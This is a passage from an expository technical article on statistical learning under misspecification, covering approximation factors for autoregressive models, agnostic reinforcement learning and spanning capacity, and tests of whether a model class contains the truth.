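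A matching hardness result shows that efficient proper learners cannot do better in general. The proof encodes Label Cover, a problem of labelling the vertices of a graph so that the labels along each edge are compatible, in the shared parameter θ. If no labelling satisfies many edges, every θ is slightly wrong in a constant fraction of contexts. Over H tokens, these errors shift the number of 1s by about a standard deviation, which can be detected from one sequence. An efficient learner with a factor below a small constant times √H in every dimension could therefore be used to solve an NP-hard problem with an efficient randomized algorithm. The theorem does not cover improper learners or problems with d well below √H. An unrestricted model could solve the hard cases in the proof by reading the answer from the context.

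### Is the distance to blame?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, attribute the factor H to the choice of Hellinger distance. The KL divergence between two sequence distributions is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token. They show that if KL measures both the learner's error and the best member's, maximum likelihood has an approximation factor close to 1 at any length. The factor H appears in the estimation error instead. A lower bound shows that it is unavoidable there, but more data can reduce the estimation error. They assume a limit on how far any model's next-token probability can fall below the source's.

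A factor close to 1 is useful only if the best KL divergence is small. In the rare-context example, maximum likelihood finds the best member in KL, with a divergence of 0.438, and Jiang and colleagues show that every member has a divergence of at least 0.313 at any H. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.438 guarantees only that average scores between 0 and 1 are within 0.47 of the source's, whereas the Hellinger distance for θ = 0 guarantees that they are within 0.045. KL is the right measure for compressing text or predicting each token with low log loss, but Hellinger distance is better suited to a model whose outputs will be judged by a bounded score.

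Developers who train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher sometimes reverse the divergence and minimize KL(Q‖P). This penalizes the student for producing what the teacher would not, so the student can concentrate on behaviour it can represent. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that common versions of this method can fail when the student generates its own training sequences. In their example, the learner chooses between a nearly perfect student and a bad one. The bad student often reaches a state that the good one handles poorly but would almost never visit. The good student therefore looks worse on the bad student's sequences, and a learner training on them may keep the bad one.

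Their remedy gives less weight to sequences that a candidate would rarely generate itself. Reverse KL can also be infinite, as in the rare-context example, where the source never produces a 0 after the rare context but every model sometimes does.

### What this implies for trained language models

Even with unlimited text and a perfect optimizer, training may not produce the best generator in the model class. In the example, this happens because both contexts share one parameter. With a separate θ for each, maximum likelihood would choose 0 for the common context and 1 for the rare one, and the error would be 0.002 again. A large network has more room to treat contexts separately, so the risk is greater for small models and for students that imitate a larger teacher. Neither Rohatgi and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues trained a model to measure how often this happens in practice. Both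 analyse linear models with fixed features, whereas a transformer learns its features, and the hard cases come from cryptography and graph problems rather than text.

The guarantees are also useful only when some model in the class is close to the source over whole sequences. Suppose the tokens are independent and a model's squared Hellinger distance from the source is 0.001 at each token. Over 10,000 tokens the affinity is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.007, and the squared distance is 1.99 out of a possible 2. If no model in the class does better, even a guarantee of coming within a constant factor of the smallest squared distance is useless. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore doubt that this notion of misspecification suits language model pre-training, and ask for one that allows useful guarantees when the distance is large.

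Distillation is easier to test than pre-training because the teacher's probabilities are known, so a developer can estimate the distance between teacher and student from samples. In the walking task, Foster and colleagues estimated the distance between an imitator and its expert, and the estimate closely tracked the imitator's reward. When they trained with squared error instead of log loss, the estimate predicted the reward better than the validation loss did.

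## What can be done when nobody can promise that the class contains the truth?

A designer who doesn't know whether the class contains the truth can settle for the best policy in the class, let the class grow with the data, or test whether the assumption holds. All three work better for prediction than for decisions over many steps. If the class at least comes close to containing the truth, disagreement-based regression can also limit the error caused by the mismatch.

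### Competing with the best policy over many steps

In agnostic policy learning, the learner must find a policy whose value is within ε of that of the best policy in a class Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal one. In the 2025 thesis, Li argues for this goal partly because a good policy can be simple even when the transitions and optimal values are too complicated to model.

In the worst case the price is high. Let A be the number of actions, H the horizon and |X| the number of states, and let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and 1. For some classes, every learner needs on the order of

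min(A^H, |Π|, |X|A)/ε²

samples, even with a simulator that returns a reward and next state for any state and action. This is the counterpart of the no-free-lunch theorem for classification. A learner can roughly match each of the three terms. It can run every policy in Π about 1/ε² times, or estimate the rewards and transitions of every state separately. The A^H term comes from importance sampling over whole trajectories:

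1. In each of n episodes, choose every action uniformly at random.
2. For each policy in Π, find the episodes in which it would have taken the same action at every step. Add up their total rewards and multiply by A^H/n.
3. Return the policy with the highest result.

A random episode matches a given policy's choices with probability 1/A^H. Multiplying by A^H corrects for this, so each estimate is right on average. Its variance is at most A^H/n, and on the order of A^H ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes are enough to estimate every policy in the class. When episodes have only one step, this is the method agnostic bandit learners use.

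With two actions and 20 steps, A^H is 1,048,576, so only about one episode in a million matches a given policy. For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of about 16 billion episodes. With five steps, the bound is about 500,000.

The method ignores the states when it weights an episode, so it still works if the learner observes only part of each state. It also needs far fewer episodes when the policies in Π resemble the logging policy, which produced the data. Jiang and Xie show that C^H replaces A^H if no policy in Π chooses any action more than C times as often as the logging policy does. For C = 1.05 and 20 steps, C^H is about 2.7.

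### Spanning capacity

The worst case above depends only on the size of the problem. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduced *spanning capacity*, which measures the difficulty of a particular policy class. The spanning capacity of Π is the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies can together reach at a single step, over all steps and all environments with deterministic transitions.

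Suppose each policy takes action 0 everywhere except in one state, where it takes action 1. Such a policy leaves the path of the always-0 policy at most once, so at step h the whole class can reach at most h + 1 state-action pairs. Over 20 steps the capacity is 21, even if Π contains a million policies. If each policy may have up to ℓ exceptions, the capacity grows as H^ℓ.

A learner needs at least as many samples as the capacity, because the environment's only reward could be at any one of the reachable pairs. With a simulator, it doesn't need many more. It draws a starting state, samples one next state for each action that some policy in Π would take there, and repeats this at each new state until the last step. The resulting tree is a deterministic environment, so the capacity limits its width. Each tree provides one sample of the total reward of every policy in Π. For the million policies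 with one exception, 3,823 trees of at most 230 simulator calls each are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. That is at most about 880,000 calls, compared with 16 billion episodes for importance sampling.

In general, Li proves an upper bound of order H·(capacity)·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² and a lower bound of order (capacity)·ln(1/δ)/ε². The capacity therefore determines whether agnostic learning is feasible with a simulator. For many common classes, it is too large. For example, linear policies, which pick the action with the highest linear score, have a capacity exponential in H.

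### Learning without a simulator

To build a tree, the learner has to try several actions from the same state. If transitions are deterministic, it can return to a state by repeating the actions that led there. If transitions are random and there are many states, the learner may never see the same state twice.

Li shows that this difference matters by constructing, for any whole number ℓ from 2 to H, a class of about 1/ε^ℓ policies whose capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2). Without a simulator, any learner needs on the order of min(1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)) episodes. With a simulator, the number grows only as 1/ε², apart from logarithms. For ℓ = 4, ε = 0.001 and a long enough horizon, that is a trillion episodes without a simulator and a million with one, ignoring factors that do not depend on ε.

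In the construction, each episode starts in one of an enormous number of puzzles. In a fraction ε of them, following a secret policy to the end raises the chance of a reward from 1/2 to 3/4. In the rest, the chance is 1/2 whatever the learner does. The learner cannot tell from its observations whether a move was right, and it almost never meets the same puzzle again, so it has to test the policies against the rewards nearly one by one.

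A further condition, the sunflower property, makes learning without a simulator possible. It requires that each policy in Π behave like some member of a small core of policies until it reaches one of a small set of special states, which can differ from policy to policy. In the one-exception class, the core needs only 21 members: the policy that always takes action 0 and, for each of the 20 steps, the policy that takes action 1 at that step and 0 elsewhere. Exploring with random core policies then multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 21 instead of a million, and the learner explores separately from the special states it can reach often enough. The number of episodes is polynomial in the capacity, the size of the core, the number of special states, ln|Π| and 1/ε. Neither a low capacity nor the sunflower property is enough alone, and the thesis does not identify a condition that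 is both necessary and sufficient.

### What policy learning cannot do

Value-based learners can exploit an environment with a simple hidden structure, such as a few hidden states that generate all the observations. Li proves that learners given only a policy class cannot do so in general, even if the class contains an optimal policy.

The proof uses a combination lock with H steps and two actions. At each step, the hidden state is good or bad. The right action keeps a good state good, a wrong action makes it bad for the rest of the episode, and only a full correct sequence earns a reward. Π contains all 2^H fixed action sequences. Each hidden state appears as a random image from a vast set, so the learner cannot tell good states from bad ones. Even with a simulator that provides the next image for either action, the learner has to guess the whole sequence, which takes a number of samples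 exponential in H.

A value-based learner would start with candidate functions that assign a value to every image, so each candidate implies which images are good. If a small class F of these functions contains Q*, a learner with a simulator needs a number of samples polynomial in ln|F|, H, 1/ε and a measure of how many situations the policies can reach, which is 2 here. This doesn't contradict Li's theorem, because ln|F| is exponential in H when F covers every possible assignment of images.

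Whether Π contains the truth can matter again when the learner can ask an expert for the value of any action. If Π contains the expert's policy, a number of samples polynomial in ln|Π|, A and H is enough. If it doesn't, Li shows that the number may have to grow in proportion to the spanning capacity.

Starting some episodes from informative states helps less. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) assumes that the learner can start episodes from a distribution that covers the states any policy reaches. Even then, some classes that contain an optimal policy require a number of episodes exponential in H. If the distribution meets the stronger condition that no action in any state leads to a next state more than C times as often as the distribution produces it, the exponent falls to order √H, but it remains of order H if Π contains no optimal policy.

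The algorithm behind the improvement learns the last steps first, in blocks of √H steps. Importance sampling within a block multiplies the required sample size by A^√H, and each boundary between blocks can multiply the error by C. The bound at the boundaries relies on realizability. An optimal policy is at least as good as the learned one from every state, so the learner's loss is never negative, and C limits how much it can grow when the distribution of states changes. Without realizability, the best policy in the class may be better than the learned one in some states and worse in others, so gains and losses that cancel in the data may not cancel under a different distribution of states. Even with realizability, the improvement is modest. For two actions, 100 steps and C = 4, the factor (AC)^(2√H) is about 10^18, compared with 10^30 for importance sampling over whole episodes.

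### Letting the class grow

In supervised learning, a designer can accept that no class of manageable size contains the truth and use larger classes as the data accumulate. Statisticians call such a sequence of classes a sieve. Suppose f*(x) = x for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the learner fits a constant in each of k equal bins. No piecewise-constant function of this kind equals f*. The approximation error is 1/(12k²) and the estimation error is about 0.25k/n.

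With 1,000 examples, the best choice is 9 bins, which gives a total error of about 0.0033. With a million examples, the best choice is 87 bins, and the error falls to about 0.000033. A learner that kept 9 bins would never get below 0.0010. The truth here is a straight line, and a learner that used only straight lines would have an error of about 0.0005 with 1,000 examples and 0.0000005 with a million. A growing class therefore does not remove the advantage of a small class that contains the truth.

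Structural risk minimization chooses the class automatically by minimizing the sum of a rule's training error and a penalty that grows with the size of its class. In the earlier interval example, the true label is 1 between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the learner can choose between the eleven thresholds and the 55 intervals that join two of the same cut-offs. If the two classes split the failure probability as Sutherland's subclasses do, then with 100 examples and δ = 0.01 the penalty is about 0.20 for thresholds and 0.24 for intervals. The best threshold mislabels about a fifth of the sample, for a total of about 0.40. The best interval mislabels none of it, so its total is about 0.24 and the learner chooses it. Comparing the two fitted rules on held-out data would be another way to choose between the classes.

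A larger class adds estimation error, but this error shrinks with more data and shows up on held-out examples, so a designer can try a larger neural network and go back to the smaller one if it predicts worse. Agnostic policy learning is similar, since enlarging Π cannot lower the value of its best policy, although it may increase the spanning capacity.

Enlarging the class is not always safe for methods that need Bellman completeness, because adding a function to a complete class can make it incomplete. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from the backup of a function in the class to the class. In the earlier two-state example, adding the function (1, 2) to the class that contains only zero raises this error from 0 to 0.8. The class of all functions is complete, but on a large state space no learner can search it with a reasonable amount of data. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement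 Learning*, Steier (2025) listed as an open problem how approximation, estimation and coverage errors trade off in offline learning with a misspecified class.

### What does a perfect fit show?

A perfect fit to the training data is stronger evidence that a class contains the truth when the class could have fitted few other labellings. Suppose the labels of 20 examples are coin flips. Thresholds can produce only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings, so the probability that one of them fits is about 1 in 50,000. For a class of a million rules, the probability may be as high as 95%. A perfect fit on 20 examples is therefore strong evidence of a pattern if the class is thresholds, but hardly any evidence if it is the larger class. With 40 examples, the larger class fits coin flips at most about once in a million samples. Networks that can fit random labels on their whole training set are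 like the larger class with 20 examples, so their zero training error alone is not evidence of realizability.

If an annotator flips a tenth of the labels, the true threshold will disagree with the labels on about a tenth of the sample. A rule that fits every label has reproduced the annotator's mistakes, so it differs from the truth. The class containing that rule might also contain the truth, but the perfect fit is no evidence that it does.

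### Checking a class against data

When labels are noisy, a goodness-of-fit test needs an estimate of the noise variance that does not depend on the class to detect that the truth is missing. Repeated measurements can provide this estimate. Suppose f*(x) = x², the class contains only straight lines, and the noise variance is 0.01. If the learner sees two independent labels for each input, half of their average squared difference estimates the noise variance, whatever f* is. The best line has a squared loss of 0.0156, which exceeds the noise variance by 0.0056, the line's approximation error. With 1,000 pairs and normally distributed noise, the estimates of the loss and the noise variance are typically within about 0.0005 of their true values, so the test would easily reject the lines.

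Without repeated inputs, the learner can compare the class with a richer one on held-out data. If quadratics beat the best line by a clear margin, the class of lines does not contain f*. If the richer class does no better, that is only weak evidence that the original class contains f*, since both classes may lack it.

No test can confirm in general that a class contains the truth. Suppose the class contains only the constant 1/2. In one case, every label is a fresh fair coin flip, so f* is 1/2 everywhere and the class contains it. In another, a single coin flip fixed each input's label in advance, so f* is always 0 or 1 and the class is wrong by 1/2 everywhere. The data have the same distribution in both cases until an input repeats. With a trillion equally likely inputs, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in two million chance of containing a repeat.

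A finite sample can, however, bound the error of a single rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule's error rate on 10,000 held-out examples is within 1.6 percentage points of its true error rate with 99% confidence. Jiang and Xie call this "under-appreciated" and contrast it with reinforcement learning, where even evaluating one policy from logged data is difficult. If the rule errs on 1% of the held-out examples, its true error is at most 2.6% with the same confidence, so the class containing it is approximately realizable on this distribution. If the labels are noiseless and no rule in the class fits the whole sample, the class is not exactly realizable.

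A finite sample can never confirm exact realizability on a large domain. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of including none of the inputs where it is wrong. A small average error also doesn't show that some rule in the class is close to the truth at every input, which the guarantees for misspecified bandits and covariate shift require.

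### Testing what the learner needs

Some algorithms can check their assumptions other than realizability and decline to answer if the check fails. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced this idea, called testable learning. The check is useful for linear classifiers, for example, because efficient agnostic learners exist if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, but the problem is intractable for arbitrary inputs.

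Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair the learner with a tester. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with probability at least 3/4. If the tester accepts some distribution with probability at least 1/4, then with high probability the learner's error on that distribution must be within ε of the error of the best rule in the class.

*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) gives testers that check whether the inputs' moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, match those of a Gaussian. This works for rules that lie between two simple polynomials with nearly equal averages under the Gaussian, because matching moments keep those averages close on the actual inputs. The tester does not have to establish that the inputs are Gaussian, which *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes is impossible for an arbitrary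 distribution. For example, samples from a huge finite set of points, itself drawn once from a Gaussian, would look Gaussian until a point repeated.

The same work proves that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for testable learning. Benedek and Itai's class of finite sets lacks uniform convergence, so it is not testably learnable, even though a learner that knows the inputs are uniform can learn it from one example.

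Testable learning does not test whether the class contains the truth. If the class does contain it and the labels are clean, the learner can measure its rule's error on fresh examples and decline to answer if the error is not near zero. *Relatively Smart* (2026) therefore calls the realizable version of the problem trivial. In the agnostic version, the learner can't tell from a held-out error of 20% whether another rule in the class would have reached 5%.

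*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) comes closer to a test of realizability. It assumes, among other things, that a linear classifier generates the labels and that each label is then flipped with a probability below one half. If the tester accepts, the learner returns a classifier and a certificate that its error is nearly the best possible, but acceptance does not prove that the assumptions hold. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes the general pattern as an algorithm that gives either a correct answer or none, and always gives an answer when its assumptions hold.

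### Bellman errors and the double-sampling problem

For value functions, the natural test is the Bellman equation. A learner could compute the average squared difference between f(s, a) and the target r + max f(s′, a′), and reject the class if no member makes it small. But when transitions are random, this average equals

(Bellman residual)² + Var(r + max f(s′, a′)),

averaged over the states and actions in the data. In ordinary regression the noise is the same for every function, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them. Here the variance depends on f.

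This is why Q* had a larger squared error than a candidate that assigns 0.5 to all three states in the earlier example, where one state leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1.

Two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, as two labels per input did in the regression test. The learner computes one difference from each next state and multiplies the two. For Q* in that example, the product is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so it averages zero and the noise no longer adds to the estimated error of Q*. This need for a second draw is the double-sampling problem. A simulator can supply the second draw, and deterministic transitions make it unnecessary, but a logged dataset with many states rarely contains the same state twice.

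The two remedies from offline learning assume either completeness or a second class that contains the right density ratio, so they test one assumption about a class by relying on another.

Steier says completeness is "rarely checkable in practice" but proposes a diagnostic for linear classes. It fits value functions to data from a random policy and rejects the features if the held-out Bellman residuals grow with the horizon. Such growth is a useful warning, but it could also come from next-state values that vary more at some steps than at others. A random policy may also never reach the states where the class fails.

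A value estimate with small residuals can also have a large error. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) expresses the error as the discounted sum of the residuals at the states that follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, a residual of 0.01 at every state adds up to an error of 1. Calibration corrects predictions so that they match the average target among states with the same prediction, but it does not guarantee accuracy either. If half of the states are worth 0, half are worth 1, and each state leads back to itself, a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated but off by 0.5 at every state.

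Morimura's experiments estimate the residuals from one-step targets. The paper also analyses a way to estimate the error itself, by comparing predictions with the total rewards of complete episodes. These episodes must come from the policy under evaluation, so the method tests an estimate of that policy's values, not of Q*. A learner that can run its policy for 10,000 episodes can estimate the policy's average total reward to within 0.016 with 99% confidence, without any assumption about the class. But that average does not bound the distance to the best policy. In the 30-step game with one rewarded ending among a billion, almost every policy the learner could try has a value of 0, just as it would if no ending were rewarded.
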